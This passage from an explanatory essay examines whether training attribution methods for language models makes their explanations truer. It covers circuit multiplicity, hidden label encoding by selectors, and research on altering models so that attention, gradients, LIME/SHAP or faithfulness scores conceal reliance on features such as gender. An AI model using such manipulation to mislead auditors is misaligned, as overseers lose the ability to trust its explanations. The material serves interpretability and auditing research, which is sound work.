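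The best reply is to deploy the retrained model. Unlike ROAR, masked fine-tuning lets researchers test the same classifier that handles users' inputs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar require that the tested classifier be the one deployed, and they accept that developers must therefore plan for faithfulness before deployment.

This reply is more persuasive the less the developer has to give up. A team that was going to fine-tune RoBERTa anyway loses little, because performance stayed the same on all 16 datasets. A team that chooses Steerling-8B over a stronger generator gives up more. The reply doesn't help someone who has to explain an answer that another company's model has already given.

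The deployed model must also remain able to handle masked prompts. Fine-tuning Steerling-8B on intact prompts could weaken that ability without changing the model's accuracy on ordinary questions, so a customer who does this would need to repeat the check for unfamiliar inputs to find out whether the removals were still valid.

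## Whether better training scores mean truer attributions

Training improves whatever number it optimises. AT2 raises the correlation between predicted and measured removal effects, SelfCite rewards citations with large effects, and masked fine-tuning makes a classifier accurate when words are missing. The conclusion that the resulting attributions are truer rests on four premises:

1. There is a definite fact about what the model used.
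2. The training target measures that fact.
3. What the attributor learns carries over to the inputs that matter.
4. Training cannot reach a high score by another route.

A good score on held-out examples supports only part of this, namely that the learning carries over to inputs like the training examples.

### Many mechanisms behind one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give a reason to doubt that there is a single fact about what a model used. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that compute XOR perfectly with everything else removed. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations as a set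 of logic gates. They also searched the network for two different XOR algorithms and found both, with a total of 159 perfect matches between an algorithm's steps and the network's units.

The usual criteria do not favour any one of these explanations, and preferring the simplest still leaves more than one. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once lowered the number, but the effect levelled off at about four functions.

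If "what the model used" means the algorithm inside it, a training label may therefore have no single correct value. Madsen and colleagues cite this work when they argue that post-hoc methods explain a model that never learned to make explanations valid. The experiment used toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, but they think someone would have to show why the problem disappears in larger models. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

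Questions about behaviour avoid the difficulty. Suppose the XOR network receives 1 and 0, so that it outputs 1. In all 85 circuits, changing the first input to 0 changes the output, because each circuit reproduces the network's output on all four possible inputs. Similarly, in the bridge example, removing both sentences lowers f by 4 whether the model computes 4A + 4B − 4AB or 4A + 4(1 − A)B. Once an analyst has made the five choices that Nguyen lists and has specified a change to the input, they can measure the effect of that change.

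Training can make attributions more accurate about how a model responds to a named change, such as deleting a date or replacing it. This is narrower than what users usually want to know when they ask what the model relied on, and different changes can give different answers. If several incompatible accounts fit equally well, training cannot make attributions accurate about what the model "really" used.

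### Labels that answer another question

A precise training target can still measure the wrong thing. To match a test to a question, Nguyen proposes changing only the parts of the input that can receive an attribution score, keeping fixed whatever the question holds fixed, and measuring the change in the same score that the attribution explains. The rule also applies to training targets. AT2 learns from the probability of a stored sentence when random tokens are hidden, so its training score gives no direct evidence about whether a newly generated answer would change.

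It is also easy to explain the data by mistake instead of the model. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, note that researchers often confuse finding words that predict the correct label with finding words that predict the model's output. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "The film is not bad" as negative. An attributor trained on correct labels should pick "not bad", which shows that the review is mildly positive. One trained on the model's outputs should pick "bad", which probably misled the model. The first attributor could therefore do its task very well without showing why the model made the error.

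Sometimes the training label is only a rough explanation. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, they used existing descriptions as labels. They scored each description by having a second model predict the feature's activations from it, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. The correlation was 0.433 for the labels and 0.451 for the trained model's descriptions, so matching the labels more closely would not have been an improvement.

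### Inputs unlike the training examples

The same experiment shows that explainers can score well on familiar kinds of input and still fail on others. The explainers learned only from individual features, and Li and colleagues then asked them to describe two unfamiliar kinds of input: Llama's whole internal state at a token, and the difference between its states for two prompts that differ in one detail. The table gives the same correlation measure.

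| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Held-out features | Whole states | Differences between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

On held-out features, the trained Qwen model beat both the untrained explainer and the method that copies the nearest description. It did worse than both on the two unfamiliar kinds of input, which its held-out score did not predict.

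Part of the difficulty was translating one model's internal states into another's. A 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 39.5, 12.6 and 12.2 when its training began with a random mapping between the two models' states, and 45.2, 33.8 and 20.6 when Li and colleagues fitted the mapping beforehand. Fitting it helped modestly on familiar inputs and much more on whole states.

These figures concern internal features, so they are only indirect evidence about attribution to the prompt. AT2's success with generic training data is more encouraging for prompt attribution, though using generic data was a milder change.

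The inputs that matter most are often rare, such as prompts that contain a planted instruction or lead the model to make a strange mistake. If one prompt in a hundred contains a planted instruction, an attributor that is wrong about all of those and right about the rest is still 99% accurate. Developers can test such cases separately, but only if they anticipate them.

### Answers hidden in the selection

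Some explanation methods train two networks together. A selector reads the whole input and picks a few words or pixels, and a classifier sees only those and predicts the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the selector can signal the label through which words or pixels it picks, so the classifier can predict well even if the selection doesn't contain the important evidence.

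Here is an invented example in which the selector may show only one word:

| Review | Label | Word selected |
|---|---|---|
| The film was superb. | positive | the |
| The film made me laugh. | positive | the |
| The film was dreadful. | negative | film |
| The film put me to sleep. | negative | film |

Both "the" and "film" appear in every review, so neither word's presence predicts the label. But the selector picks "the" only for positive reviews and "film" only for negative ones, and a classifier trained alongside it can learn this code. The classifier then scores 100%, although the explanation for each review is useless. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes the same trick with a full stop for one label and a comma for the other.

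Puli and colleagues turn this into a definition. A selection encodes the label if

p(label | these words are present and the selector chose them) ≠ p(label | these words are present)

For the word "the" and the label "positive", the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5. If the selector picked "superb" for the first review, both sides would be 1, so the choice would carry no hidden information.

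Joint training can favour such codes. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best-scoring selector picks at most one feature per input if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises each selected feature. They found this effect in L2X, a method of this kind, on images of handwritten digits. The classifier recognised 96.0% of digits from a single selected pixel, often a blank one in the background.

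Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, uses a separate classifier that learns from inputs with a random half of the features hidden. Because the hiding is random, this classifier has no code to learn. In the review example, it would give each label a probability of 0.5, whichever word it saw. On the digits, L2X's selections scored 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Jethani and colleagues also proposed a fix, REAL-X, which trains the selector against a separate classifier of the same kind. Its selections scored 86.7% under EVAL-X and followed the strokes of the digits.

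### Leaving out the sentence that decides

This repair doesn't prevent a subtler kind of encoding. For example, a review might say "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The closing sentence determines which adjective describes the film. A selector can use that sentence to pick the adjective that applies, then show only the adjective, so the reader can't tell why the selector chose it.

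Puli and colleagues analyse a simplified case. Two adjectives are each positive or negative at random, a third input determines which of them counts, and the label matches that adjective 90% of the time. The EVAL-X score here is the average log-probability that the independent classifier gives the correct label, so higher is better. Working it out for three selectors gives:

| What the selector shows | EVAL-X | Information in the choice | EVAL-X minus 20 × information |
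|---|---|---|---|
| The deciding input and the adjective that counts | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Only the adjective that counts | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always the first adjective | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |

The selector that shows everything relevant gets the best score, and Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score does not encode. But when selectors may show only one input, EVAL-X gives a higher score to the one that hides the deciding input. In Puli and colleagues' experiments, REAL-X, limited to one input, learned to make the same choice as this hiding selector on at least 80% of simulated examples and on every image in a test with cats and dogs. ROAR, the benchmark that retrains a model after removing the selected features, gives the hiding selector its best possible score, because nothing left in the input predicts the label.

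The last column is STRIPE-X, the score Puli and colleagues propose. It subtracts a penalty for how much the selector's choice reveals about the label beyond what the words themselves reveal. If the penalty's weight is large enough, every selection that encodes scores below every selection that does not. Trained classifiers have to estimate both the penalty and the score it is subtracted from, and the weight of 20 magnifies any error in the penalty.

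Language models can leave out the deciding sentence even when they haven't been trained to. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge reviews like the one above and list every word it had relied on. On more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below −0.69, the lowest score possible without encoding.

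None of these scores shows that the model relied on the selected words. Hsia and colleagues built a selector that took only the final answer from the model and picked the words most typical of that answer in the training data. Given ten selected words per film review, the EVAL-X classifier was 83.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier on full reviews. That drop was too small to count as a sign of encoding.

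### Models altered to look innocent

A developer might also want misleading attributions, for example when a regulator asks whether a hiring model uses gender. Several experiments have tested whether a model's attributions can change while its predictions stay nearly the same.

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. In a simple classifier, words such as "she" and "Mr." received 51.4% of the attention. After the researchers altered its training, those words received 1.3%, and accuracy went from 96.3% to 96.2%. The same type of classifier reached only 93.8% without any gender words, so the altered one was almost certainly still using them. People who saw the altered attention weights tended to believe that the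 classifier wasn't using gender words.

The manipulation did not always work. In another task, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and trained the simple classifier to move its attention away from the review. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, no better than guessing, so in that case the classifier did depend on attending to the review.

Gradients proved at least as easy to change. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) altered BERT classifiers so that their gradients pointed to irrelevant words. On film reviews, the altered model's predictions matched the original's 99% of the time. The word with the largest gradient score was a stop word, such as "the" or "of", in 13.9% of reviews before the change and 97.2% after. In biographies, gender pronouns went from scoring 15% above the average word to 56% below it.

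Integrated Gradients held up much better. On film reviews, its top word was a stop word 10.0% of the time both before and after the model was altered. Wang and colleagues credit implementation invariance, because the altered model computes nearly the same function as the original and so gets nearly the same scores. But when they also retrained the original classifier to have small gradients, the figure rose to 46.7%.

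Methods that remove or alter inputs don't use gradients, but a classifier can mislead them by exploiting differences between altered and real inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers this way. The classifiers relied on a sensitive feature for real inputs, but LIME and SHAP failed to rank it as the most important. Researchers are still working on defences, such as the one in *SHLIME* (2025).

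Hsia and colleagues used the same difference to inflate comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness. They altered a model so that it gave its usual predictions on intact film reviews but responded differently when words were missing. The score for attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and the highlighted words stayed the same. Randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 on the altered model, more than the 0.38 that LIME, the best method, scored on the unaltered one.

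These experiments used small models and show what someone can do when trying to mislead, not what ordinary training does. They also suggest a check that is harder to evade. An auditor can swap "she" for "he" throughout a real biography. The result is still an ordinary biography, so a classifier that relies on gender for real inputs should respond to the change, whatever its gradients or attention weights look like. The auditor has to know which feature to test and must also change every other clue to it, such as a first name. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible, but leave open whether one model could evade them all.

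### How the three kinds of training differ

A separate attributor such as AT2 is the least exposed to hidden codes, because the explained model stays frozen, the removals are random, and no second network learns to decode the attributor's scores. Its main risks are a training target that measures the wrong thing and inputs unlike its training examples. AT2 also relies on attention weights, so if a developer altered them, coefficients learned before the change could produce misleading scores. Learning new coefficients from measured effects might correct this, provided that some heads still carry the relevant information.

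A model trained to report its influences can predict the right answer about a hint by solving the question itself, and it can name one cause while omitting another. Rewards based on removing text do not necessarily prevent omissions. Suppose a document says "The old fee is £5", "The new fee is £8" and "The new fees apply from March", and a model correctly answers that the fee in April is £8. Citing only the second sentence earns nearly the full SelfCite reward, because "£8" is likely given that sentence alone and unlikely without it. Adding the sentence about March would hardly raise the reward, even though that sentence explains why the new fee applies.

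Training the explained model carries a different risk, because it can change how the model behaves under the test. The risk depends on what the training rewards. Masked fine-tuning rewards correct answers from whatever text remains, so it does not reward the model for becoming artificially uncertain when highlighted words are removed. A loss that acts directly on the attributions is riskier. Chrysostomou and Aletras added a loss that pulls BERT's attention towards chosen words, but Pruthi and colleagues showed that attention can change without a matching change in what the model relies on. Evidence that such training worked has to come from a test that the loss did not optimise, such as replacing a name or a date in otherwise ordinary text.
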